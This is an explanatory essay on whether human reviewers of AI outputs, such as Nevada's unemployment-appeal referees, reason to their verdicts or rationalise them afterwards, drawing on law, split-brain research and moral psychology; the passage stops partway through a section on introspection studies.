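# Do human reviewers of AI outputs reason, or justify decisions they have already made?

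## What separates reasoning to a verdict from justifying one?

In human review of AI outputs, a person (the *reviewer*) approves, corrects, rejects or ranks what an AI system has produced. This decision is the *verdict*. Many reviewers also give reasons for it, in speech or in writing, and these are the *rationale*. People can settle on a verdict first and compose the reasons afterwards, sometimes without noticing. A rationale may therefore not be a record of how the reviewer reached the verdict, though managers, courts and AI developers often read it as one.

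A reviewer of AI outputs might be a caseworker at a benefits office, handling an unemployment claim that an AI system advises denying. She can follow the advice or overrule it, and she must write down her reasons. Another might be an annotator who marks the better of two chatbot answers to the same question, a choice that a developer will use to train a model. A third might be an engineer who reads a change written by an AI coding tool and approves it for the company's software.

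The caseworker's close counterpart in Nevada is the referee, a state employee who must sign off on AI rulings in unemployment benefit appeals. The state's employment agency, DETR, has bought a Google-run tool that reviews the material from the appeal hearing, checks state law and issues a ruling, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials expect the ruling to take five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30. Without the tool, the job takes from 10 minutes to several hours. In its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), DETR stresses that referees keep full authority over every decision.

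Other agencies give similar assurances. A US veterans' official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. In a Medicare program called WISeR, private contractors screen requests for treatment and earn a share of what their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. These assurances cover who gives the verdict, but not how that person reaches it.

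### Three routes to one denial

Suppose the claimant quit a warehouse job after a shift change, and the rules deny benefits to people who quit without good cause. The caseworker denies the claim and writes: "The claimant resigned without good cause. The contract allowed the employer to change shifts, and the claimant did not ask for another shift before leaving."

The reviewer may have weighed the file before deciding. She might have leaned towards granting the claim at first because the claimant's letter makes a fair case. Then she might have found the contract clause on shifts, looked for any sign that the claimant had raised the problem with the employer, found none, and decided to deny the claim.

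The reviewer may have decided on a hunch. The letter seems evasive to her, like others she has refused, and she makes up her mind within a minute. The form requires reasons, so she then searches the file until she finds some.

Or she may have accepted the AI's recommendation because it was at the top of the screen, the system is usually right and the queue was long. She would then have found the clause and the missing request in the AI's summary and put them in her own words.

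The rationale is the same each time. Office software can make such sameness routine. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that US disability examiners have to use. It leads them through a fixed series of screens and turns their answers into a standardised explanation that judges later review. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that operators in high-stakes work fill in a justification field in their own words. They would then at least have to compose something, but the caseworker gave the same rationale in her own words on all three routes.

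The routes differ in their *operative reason*, a consideration that helped produce the verdict, so that changing it would have made the verdict less likely. The operative reason was the contract clause when she weighed the file, whatever seemed evasive in the letter when she followed the hunch, and the advice when she accepted it. In the last two cases her rationale was a *post-hoc justification*, meaning that she composed it after settling the verdict and it played no part in producing that verdict.

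None of this makes her dishonest. If the form asks for grounds that could support a denial, and she supplies them without claiming anything about her own thinking, she has said nothing false. But if she adds, "I denied it because of the contract," that is false. If she believes it, she is engaging in *confabulation*, which means giving a sincere but false account of why one decided or acted. (Neurologists use the word more narrowly, mostly for false memories after brain damage.) If she remembers that she clicked "agree" before opening the file, she is lying. A reader of the form cannot tell which it is, but the difference matters because a threat of punishment may deter a liar and will do little to deter someone who believes her own account.

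### The counterfactual test

The definition of an operative reason contains a test. Change the consideration, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the verdict would have been less likely. In symbols, a reason R is operative for a verdict V if

P(V | R present) > P(V | R absent), other things equal.

Suppose that when the caseworker weighs files, she would deny 90 in 100 claims like this one, but only 30 in 100 if the contract had promised fixed hours. The clause on hours is then strongly operative. If she decided on a hunch instead, she would deny 90 in 100 either way, and only what she wrote on the form would change.

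Lawyers use a similar but stricter test called "but-for" causation. A but-for cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened, while an operative reason need only have made the verdict more likely. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employers who allegedly fired workers for being homosexual or transgender, Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*).

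"Other things equal" means that the rest of the file and the AI's advice both stay fixed. Comparing real files that contain a shift clause with real files that lack one is not enough, since employers who write such clauses may also keep better records. If the clause is removed and the AI system switches its advice to "grant", a caseworker who accepts whatever the AI advises will switch too, but only because the AI system responded to the clause. With the advice held at "deny", her verdict would not change.

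The test can also miss reasons that did matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, on what it is to hold a belief for a reason, gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle one would keep it upright. Two reasons can support a verdict in the same way. Perhaps the contract clause alone would have persuaded the caseworker, and so would the missing request for another shift. She would then still deny if either reason were removed, just as she would if she had followed the hunch. Removing both distinguishes the two cases, because her decision would then change only if she had weighed the file.

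Another difficulty is that a consideration can cause a verdict without being a reason for it. The entry uses an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a person sees Sylvia, is rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it is not evidence for that belief. Likewise, a forty-page contract might tire the caseworker so much that she gives up and accepts the AI's advice to deny the claim. The contract changed her verdict, but she did not base the verdict on anything in it. A strict version of the test must therefore also require that the consideration moved her because she took it to bear on the claim.

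### Right, sound and true of the reviewer

People easily confuse three questions about the denial: whether it was right, whether the rationale is accurate and a proper ground for denial under the rules, and whether the rationale is what actually led the reviewer to deny.

Whether a verdict is right, whether its rationale is sound, and whether that rationale is the reviewer's actual reason are separate questions. Suppose payroll records at the back of the file show that the employer had withheld a month's wages, which is good cause for quitting. The caseworker's points about the contract and the missing request are still accurate and still count towards denial, but the wages outweigh them and the denial is wrong. A right verdict can also come with an unsound rationale. The Nevada Independent reports that in tests on old appeals, the Nevada tool at times referred to the wrong state law, and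 a ruling that cites the wrong law can still have the right outcome. An unsound rationale can also be the caseworker's actual reason, as when she misreads the contract, denies the claim because of a clause that is not there, and says so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which the person acts. A finance minister has a normative reason to tax sugary drinks if the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and she could still justify it soundly by citing obesity. Explanatory reasons account for an action whether or not the person considered them. For example, a long queue may explain why a caseworker denied a claim, even though she never considered the queue a ground for denial.

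### Does the origin of a verdict matter if the reasons are sound?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that whether a decision is justified generally does not depend on what caused it. Their subject is AI systems whose workings nobody can explain, which they think people can trust as long as the systems are reliable and their results justifiable. But their argument relies on how courts treat human judges. An American appeals judge takes the trial judge's opinion as written and asks whether the reasons in it hold up. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but that is legally irrelevant. Similarly, a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" include wetlands may privately want to protect wetlands, but that does not make the arguments any better or worse. Babic and colleagues add that even the judge who made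 a decision may not have access to its true causes. If so, a caseworker at a benefits office might be unable to give her real reasons for a decision, even if the office required them.

They make an exception in a footnote for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, which they say would be relevant. It would matter even if the opinion is sound, partly because bribery is wrong whatever its consequences, and partly because a bribed judge would have ruled the same way in a case that deserved the opposite ruling. The second reason also applies to a caseworker who denies on a hunch or because the AI advised it.

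A check protects against error only if the reviewer would have decided differently on a bad case. Nevada's contract with Google required a tool whose rulings state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. If exactly 90 of 100 rulings are correct, a referee who signs them all and writes a rationale for each leaves ten errors in place, even though 90 of those rationales may be sound. A referee who catches half the errors and spoils none of the good rulings leaves five. Both referees approve the 90 good rulings, so nobody could tell them apart by reading those cases, and the review adds value only in the other ten.

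An old philosophical puzzle has the same structure. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is innocent of murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence, but is so horrified by the crime that only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer could know the client was innocent because of the proof. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, since he thought a belief held solely because of the cards was not justified. Whoever is right about knowledge, this lawyer would be a poor choice to screen cases, because if the cards had come out differently, the proof would not have convinced the lawyer.

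An inspector could sometimes spot the ten bad rulings by their bad rationales, as a defender of Babic and colleagues could answer. But many files contain evidence for both sides, so accurate and relevant reasons for a wrong verdict are often easy to find. A rationale that omits the withheld wages reads just like one for a case in which no wages were withheld, and the inspector would have to reopen the file to tell them apart. If someone does reopen every file, it matters much less how the first reviewer reached the verdict, because the second person supplies the missing check. Nevada's courts are in a poor position to do this, because a district court there cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's (Fordham IPLJ, *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, 2024). The engineer is better placed, since automated tests or a colleague may still catch a fault in the code.

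In American law, an appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it, but may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The rule for agencies is named after the *Chenery* case. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority dismissed as "post hoc rationalization" most of what a new Secretary said in defence of her predecessor's decision nine months after it was made.

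A year earlier the Court had examined whether the reason an official gave at the time of his decision was the real one. The Commerce Secretary wanted a citizenship question on the 2020 census and cited a Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's summary of the evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), he took steps towards the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for that Act, and his staff first tried to get other agencies to request it. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the Court found his rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but also contrived. NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* quotes the majority: "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise."

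So sound reasons were not enough to uphold the decision. The precedent applies only partly to the caseworker, because the evidence pointed to a pretext, which is closer to lying than to confabulation. The *Chenery* rule also has critics. *Chenery Unmasked*, a law article, calls it "wrong — or at least not quite right" because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. That seems fair when the decision is plainly correct and the only question is whether to let it stand. But it does not help an office that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, because the office needs to know what they would do when the advice is wrong.

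### Between the two

So far the caseworker has either kept an open mind until she had read the file or made up her mind before reading it. Much real reviewing probably falls between the two. She starts with a hunch that the claim is bad, looks for grounds to deny it, and finds the payroll records. If she then grants the claim, her search was a real test of the hunch, even though she began it to find support for that hunch.

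The order of events does not determine whether a reviewer reasoned to a verdict or justified one already made. Under the philosopher Ru Ye's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on basing, a person can acquire a belief first and base it on a reason later, provided the reason comes to sustain the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account on which a belief is based on a reason, roughly, if the person would revise or give up the belief on losing that reason.

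This test also applies to a denial that began as a hunch. Suppose a colleague points out the next day that the parties had struck the shift clause from the signed contract. If the caseworker reopens the claim, the clause had become her actual reason by the time she signed the denial, so what she wrote was true. If she falls back on the missing request, and then on something else when that fails too, she is still denying the claim because of the hunch. Her denial may also depend partly on the clause and partly on the hunch. Without the clause, her chance of denying such a claim might fall from 90% to 70%, while the chance for a caseworker who had weighed the file would fall to 30%.

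## Do explanations come after the decision?

To prove that a person's account of a decision is false, a researcher has to know what caused the decision, and nobody knows that for an ordinary caseworker. But from the 1960s onwards, psychologists worked with a small group of epilepsy patients in whom they could cause a decision themselves and hide the cause from the half of the brain that controls speech.

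### A shovel for the chicken shed

Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading across it. Most of these "split-brain" patients talked and behaved much as before, and only special tests showed what they had lost.

The tests rely on the brain's crossed wiring. When someone looks at a dot on a screen, anything left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere and anything right of it goes to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. An intact corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres, so people can name what they see on either side. After the operation, a picture left of the dot reaches only the right hemisphere. Patients then say they saw nothing, yet they can easily point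 to a similar object, according to Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). The picture has to disappear before the eyes can move towards it, so LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, kept words on the screen for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

In the best-known split-brain test, Joseph LeDoux and Michael Gazzaniga flashed two pictures at once to P.S., a right-handed boy who had the operation in January 1976. A chicken's claw on the right went to his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left went to his right hemisphere. P.S. then had to choose matching pictures from a set in front of him, which he could see in full. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a snow shovel, so each hand picked the correct match for the picture sent to the hemisphere that controlled it.

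The experimenters asked P.S. why he had chosen those two. In a memoir by Gazzaniga, P.S. answers, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken," and then explains that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed." In *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, a teaching page, his answer begins "I saw a claw and I picked the chicken", but the shed is in both versions.

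He had pointed to the shovel with his left hand because of the snow scene. The hemisphere that produced his answer had no information about snow, only about the claw, the cards and where his hands were pointing. His explanation about the shed was a confabulation, and the experimenters could be confident of that because they had chosen the snow scene.

Gazzaniga also describes tests with patients whose right hemisphere could read. When the word "laugh" reached only the right hemisphere, one patient laughed. Asked why, the patient joked that the researchers had a funny way of making a living, coming round every month to run tests. When the word was "walk", patients got up to leave, and when asked where they were going, one might mention getting a Coke from the house. A sceptic could argue that P.S. took his question for a puzzle about how the pictures go together, but that is harder to argue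 for these patients, who were asked about their own actions. A shovel is useful in a chicken shed, so if P.S. did read the question that way, he said nothing false about himself.

A patient known as V.P. gave the same kind of answer about her mood. A device showed only her right hemisphere a film of a man pushing someone off a balcony and throwing a firebomb after him. She reported seeing a white flash and perhaps some red trees. She also felt nervous, and suggested that the room or Gazzaniga might be the cause. She told an assistant that she liked Gazzaniga but was scared of him just then.

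Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains a system that monitors what the rest of the brain does and composes an explanation for it. He called this system the "interpreter", and he believes everyone has one. His patients knew about their surgery, but he never heard any of them give it as the reason for a choice.

### From P.S. to an intact brain

The evidence comes from very few people. Surgeons have performed the operation on perhaps a hundred or more patients, but researchers have studied fewer than a dozen closely, because many had other brain damage or incomplete cuts. A newer group, described in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, includes only eight adults, six with a complete cut and two with a partial one.

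P.S. was also unusual even among these patients. His right hemisphere could not speak, but it understood language and could answer questions by having his left hand arrange Scrabble letters. When LeDoux and colleagues asked who he was, it spelled "Paul". When they asked what job he would pick, it spelled "automobile race", although he said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. They warned that his case showed what can exist in a brain, not what normally does. His left hand could in principle have spelled "snow" to explain the shovel, so his spoken answer was not the only one he might have given.

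Researchers disagree about the more basic question of how divided these patients are. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes tests that Yair Pinto and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran on two patients over several years. The patients could not compare shapes on opposite sides of the screen, as the classical account predicts. But they could report a shape on either side with either hand or in speech, which the classical account rules out. Pinto's team concluded that each patient still had a single consciousness.

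In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) got a different result with new patients. They gave each patient tasks that one hemisphere could do alone and tasks that needed both. For example, a blindfolded patient had to name an object held in the right hand, and then one held in the left. The three patients with a complete cut showed the classical disconnection. A fourth, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the corpus callosum in place, showed none, even on touch and language tasks that researchers had thought needed the parts that were cut. Older findings are therefore hard to interpret when no brain scan confirmed that the cut was complete.

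Time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. Bekir and colleagues tested their three fully split patients between 6 and 34 months after the operation, and Pinto's team tested theirs many years after. Over time a patient may learn to use the smaller connections that surgeons leave in place, or to pick up cues from their own movements, such as a slight turn of the eyes. In one of Gazzaniga's own examples, information passed between the hemispheres without the patient being able to report it. He flashed "pink" to the right hemisphere of a patient called J.W. and "bottle" to the left. J.W. pointed to a pink bottle with his right hand, which his left hemisphere controlled, and said that pink was a nice colour.

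P.S.'s answer was still false. The snow scene guided his hand but was missing from what he said, whether he had one consciousness or two. The later findings do weaken the idea that the part of him that spoke was completely cut off from the snow scene and so could not have known the real reason for his choice.

The harder step is from these patients to people with an intact brain. Suppose that for a share *u* of decisions the true cause is out of the speaker's reach, and that in a share *c* of those cases the speaker gives a false account without realising it. The share of all decisions that end in this kind of confabulation is then

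*u* × *c*.

The split-brain tests suggest that *c* can be high. They don't provide an estimate of *u* for anyone else, because they relied on the surgery and brief flashes to push *u* as close to 1 as possible. With *c* at 0.9, people would confabulate about 4.5% of their decisions if *u* were 0.05, and about 72% if *u* were 0.8. V.P.'s later history also suggests that confabulation depends on *u*. Two years after the early tests, her right hemisphere had developed speech, and she could then say directly why she was smiling when the experimenters had flashed the command to smile.

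Gazzaniga would put *u* high. He writes that 98% of what the brain does happens outside awareness, and gives the example that he has no idea how his brain sends his fingers to the right keys when he types. But he presumably knows that he is typing a particular word because it is the one he wants. Similarly, a caseworker can know that a contract clause persuaded her without knowing anything about her neurons. Finding out how often people don't know their own reasons requires experiments on people who have had no surgery.

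In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised students to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. The students then judged short stories more harshly when the stories contained their word. One story described a student representative who did nothing wrong. He chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Some students whose word appeared in the story still condemned him, explaining that he seemed to be up to something. As with P.S., the experimenters knew of a cause that the person giving the explanation was unaware of.

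The effect of disgust may be smaller than it looked. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled experiments that had used smells, tastes, pictures and other means to disgust people before they made moral judgements. On average, disgust made the judgements only slightly harsher, and the difference disappeared after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The students' odd explanations still demonstrate that a healthy person can do what P.S. did, but they are poor evidence that unrelated feelings drive most moral judgements.

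### Haidt's six links

By then Haidt had proposed a general theory in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He drew on Gazzaniga's patients and on experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people misreported what had influenced them. His "social intuitionist model" holds that moral judgements usually come from quick, automatic intuitions, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, in conversation. He compared someone reasoning about a moral question to a lawyer defending a client, whereas others had compared them to a judge or a scientist looking for the truth.

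The model has six links. Suppose Ana hears that a neighbour has secretly read his teenage daughter's diary, and then discusses it with Ben.

1. *Intuitive judgement.* Ana feels a flash of disapproval and finds herself thinking that it was wrong, without being aware of any steps in between.
2. *Post-hoc reasoning.* She looks for reasons that support this judgement, and comes up with the damage to the daughter's trust.
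3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She gives Ben this reason. It works on him by producing an intuition of his own, perhaps because he pictures the girl finding out.
4. *Social persuasion.* Ben may also shift merely because Ana, whom he likes, disapproves. She need not give him any reason.
5. *Reasoned judgement.* Ana may reason her way to a conclusion that goes against her first feeling, for instance by applying a principle about when parents may intrude.
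6. *Private reflection.* Thinking it over may give her a new intuition that competes with the first. She imagines being a father who fears that his daughter is in danger, and feels differently.

Haidt thought that moral judgement normally uses the first four links. He thought people use the last two rarely, mainly when the first intuition is weak and they have the time and ability to think. When Ben answers, the third and fourth links run from him to Ana, and what he says may change her mind.

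So even on Haidt's account, reasons have effects. Ana came up with the point about trust after she had decided, so for her it is a post-hoc justification, but it can still be the reason Ben turns against the father. A caseworker's rationale could influence a supervisor in the same way. Anyone who asks whether a stated reason produced a decision needs to specify whose decision they mean.

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003). They argued that fast intuitions can reflect earlier thinking, and that people also choose what they attend to and which situations they enter. Someone who gave up meat after reading the arguments against eating it may, years later, recoil at a steak immediately and without reasoning. An experienced caseworker may likewise recognise a weak claim within seconds because she has worked through hundreds of similar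 ones. Even so, a different contract clause might well have given her a different hunch. Speed alone therefore does not prove that reasons played no part in a judgment.

Other people's arguments can also do more than trigger a new gut feeling. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with an argument defending it. Some read a weak argument, that the act added to the love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so is no guide when the couple use contraception. People who had to answer immediately responded much the same to both arguments. Those who had to wait two minutes were more accepting of the incest after the strong argument than after the weak one. It is not obvious why two minutes of thought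 would make people more sensitive to an argument's quality if arguments worked only by triggering feelings.

Haidt could fit this result into the fifth or sixth link of his model. Because the model has a link for every route from reason to judgement, it is difficult to refute by showing that people sometimes take one of them. Haidt and his critics disagree about how often people take these routes. Making people wait two minutes made a difference, but most people who judge a story or review a claim are not made to wait.

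### Verdicts without reasons?

The sibling story comes from *Moral Dumbfounding*, the study that did most to support Haidt's case. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy wrote it in 2000 but never published it in a journal. They interviewed 30 University of Virginia students about several stories. In one, an adult brother and sister have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory takes home a piece of a donated human body that the staff are about to destroy, then cooks and eats it.

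In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt recalled that only 20% of the students accepted what the siblings did and 13% accepted the woman's meal. The interviewer gently argued against whatever reasons they gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception. Students often dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict. Some admitted that they were sure the act was wrong but could not explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. This was less common when they discussed a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife, a case where they had reasons and mostly stood by them.

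This resembles the caseworker whose real reason is the hunch and who offers a new ground each time one fails. But P.S. had an answer at once and seemed satisfied with it, whereas the dumbfounded students noticed and admitted that they had run out of answers. Dumbfounding is therefore stronger evidence that people can keep a verdict after running out of reasons for it than that they invent reasons without noticing.

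It may not even be evidence of the first, if the students had good reasons that the interviewer refused to count. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman tested this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), named after the siblings. Their participants tended to doubt that the encounter would be harmless, despite what the story stated. A participant who expects it to damage the siblings' relationship has an ordinary reason to condemn it. Many also held that such an act violates a moral norm, which is a reason too, even if an interviewer will not accept it. Once the researchers set aside people who endorsed either kind of reason, they found hardly anyone who was truly dumbfounded.

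An act can also be risky without doing any harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody, but most people would still condemn the drive. Matthew Stanley, Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied this idea to stories about taboo acts in *A Reason-Based Explanation for Moral Dumbfounding* (2019). People judged an act more wrong the more likely they thought it was that the characters could have caused harm. When the researchers drew attention to harms that could have happened but had not, people's judgements became more severe.

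That second step comes close to the counterfactual test for an operative reason, so it is stronger evidence than anything participants could say about themselves. But harsher judgments when the risk is prominent do not prove that people would have accepted the act had they thought it perfectly safe. Risk may have been one reason among several, such as disgust or a norm.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues defended the evidence for dumbfounding in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020). They pointed out that ticking "it could cause harm" on a researcher's list does not show that a person's judgement rests on harm. Someone who relies on a reason should be able to mention it without prompting and apply it in other cases. So they asked people for their reasons before offering a list, and tested whether those people condemned other acts that carried a risk of harm. Few people named harm as a reason,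 endorsed that reason and applied it consistently. McHugh and colleagues again found dumbfounding by this stricter standard.

Their standard may be too strict. People apply nearly all their principles unevenly, and a reason can move someone who is bad at putting it into words, so failing to name a reason is weak evidence that there was none. Still, the objection to Royzman and colleagues is sound. A list gives people reasons they may never have considered, and they may endorse ones that played no part in their decision. An auditor who questions caseworkers about old files would face both problems. A caseworker who goes quiet may have had a reason she cannot express, and a colleague who agrees with each reason the auditor suggests may never have thought of any of them.

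### Reasons made for other people

In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) proposed that reasoning evolved for argument, which could explain why people would compose reasons too late to guide their own decisions. By "reasoning" they mean the ability to find and evaluate reasons for a conclusion, as opposed to automatic inferences, such as expecting rain on seeing a dark sky. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners have to be careful about what they accept. Offering reasons helps speakers convince careful listeners, and judging those reasons helps listeners avoid being fooled.

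On this view, looking mainly for support for one's own side is not a flaw in reasoning, because an advocate should do that as long as someone else argues the other side. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason poorly alone and much better when they argue with others who disagree.

In a standard reasoning puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998) that only 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with around three-quarters of small groups that discussed it. Listeners in those groups,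 including many who began with the wrong answer, must have recognised a good argument when they heard one.

But a card puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, and arguing works less well when people disagree about values or contested facts. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of the death penalty and half against. All of them read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it does not. Each side judged the study that supported its own view to be better done, and the students reported becoming more convinced of what they already believed. If listeners always judged this way, arguments would seldom persuade anyone, and the ability to produce them would be of little use. Mercier and Sperber can answer that listeners need only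 respond to good arguments often enough for arguing to be useful. That is plausible, but the theory then explains less about the cases where people argue most.

Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, raised another objection in *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*, his 2011 commentary on their article. People also use explicit reasoning to plan for situations they have never met. Someone deciding alone whether there is enough water to cross a desert has nobody to persuade and a strong interest in being right. Good performance in groups shows that argument improves reasoning, but does not by itself show that reasoning evolved for argument. A group is also more likely than one person to include someone who sees the answer.

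The evolutionary claim is difficult to test directly, but another part of the theory does not depend on it. People who expect to defend a decision may look for a defensible option before they choose. Itamar Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied how shoppers choose between two good products when a third is clearly worse than one of them. The third product gives them an easy argument for the one that is better than it, and more people choose that one than when the third is absent. The effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others. In such a case, the need for a rationale helped produce the decision. That may not make the decision better, for example if a caseworker denies a claim because a denial is easier to write up.

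### Learning from one's own behaviour

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman proposes that rationalisation serves a function even without an audience. A person acts, then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. Cushman accepts that this gives a false account of what caused the action, but he claims that the adopted beliefs can still be true and the desires useful, and that they can improve later decisions.

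The argument starts from the fact that people often act without reasoning, from instinct, habit or the norms they grew up with. Evolution, trial and error, and earlier generations have shaped these, so they can carry information that the person has never put into words. For example, someone may soak and cook bitter cassava, which can release cyanide when raw, only because everyone in the village does. If they ask themselves why they do it and conclude that the raw root must be dangerous, they are wrong about their original reason but right about cassava. The conclusion also helps them when they come across an unfamiliar root.

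People use a similar inference to understand each other. When someone takes an umbrella, an observer guesses that the person expects rain and wants to stay dry. In the language of probability, with *A* for the action, *B* for beliefs and *D* for desires,

P(*B*, *D* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*, *D*) × P(*B*, *D*).

An observer explaining someone's action favours beliefs and desires that were plausible to begin with and would have made the action likely. Cushman proposes that people use this method on themselves. The method assumes that beliefs and desires caused the action. In rationalisation that assumption is wrong, so he calls the result a useful fiction. How useful it is depends on whether the habit or instinct behind the action contained any information.

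Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students do an hour of dull work, such as turning pegs on a board. They then paid some of them one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant that it was fun. Afterwards the students rated their enjoyment on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars and +1.35 among those paid one dollar. Twenty dollars was an obvious reason to lie. The students paid one dollar had no such reason, and seem to have concluded that they had liked the work. But they had praised it because an experimenter asked them to, so their praise was not evidence that the work was enjoyable, and their beliefs became less accurate.

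On Cushman's account, rationalisation can usually extract something true and still go wrong when an experimenter arranges the behaviour. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn, in his commentary *Rationalization Is Irrational and Self-Serving, but Useful* (2020), thinks that rationalisation serves a different purpose in cases like the dull work. On his account, people change their attitudes to protect their view of themselves as competent, decent and consistent, which keeps them motivated. Students who decide that the work was fun can avoid seeing themselves as people who lied for a dollar.

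These explanations make different predictions about unflattering behaviour. If rationalisation serves to extract information, people should learn from an embarrassing habit as readily as from a flattering one. If it serves to protect the self-image, they should be quicker to find a belief that excuses them. The dull-work experiment fits Quilty-Dunn's account better, because the new belief was false and comforting. But it does not show which account is right for habits and norms acquired over years, where Cushman's is most plausible.

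The source of a caseworker's first verdict matters a great deal, because the reason she gives for it afterwards can shape her later decisions. Suppose she denies a claim on a hunch that reflects hundreds of earlier files, writes that the claimant never asked for another shift, and comes to believe that this was decisive. It played no part in that denial, but next time she may look for such a request first, and it will then affect her decision. If the hunch was good, she has learned something from it. But if she was following the AI's advice, her new belief comes from the AI's judgement rather than her own experience. If that advice was wrong, she may repeat the mistake on a later file, even if the AI gives no advice on it.

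## How accurately can people say why they decided?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people with healthy brains often cannot observe how they reach their decisions. They thought that people explain themselves by working out what would plausibly cause such behaviour, even if they feel that they are using *introspection* (reporting on their own mental states or processes from the inside). For example, someone who says they enjoyed a party "because of the people" may only have considered why anybody enjoys parties, and then checked that nobody they disliked was there. Such an explanation can still be right, just as a guess about a stranger can be.

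### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In a study presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it, and most looked worried by the question.

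In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These figures suggest that about half of the students who gave a prompted answer would have given it anyway, so some of them may have stated their true reason. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more than the influence being tested.

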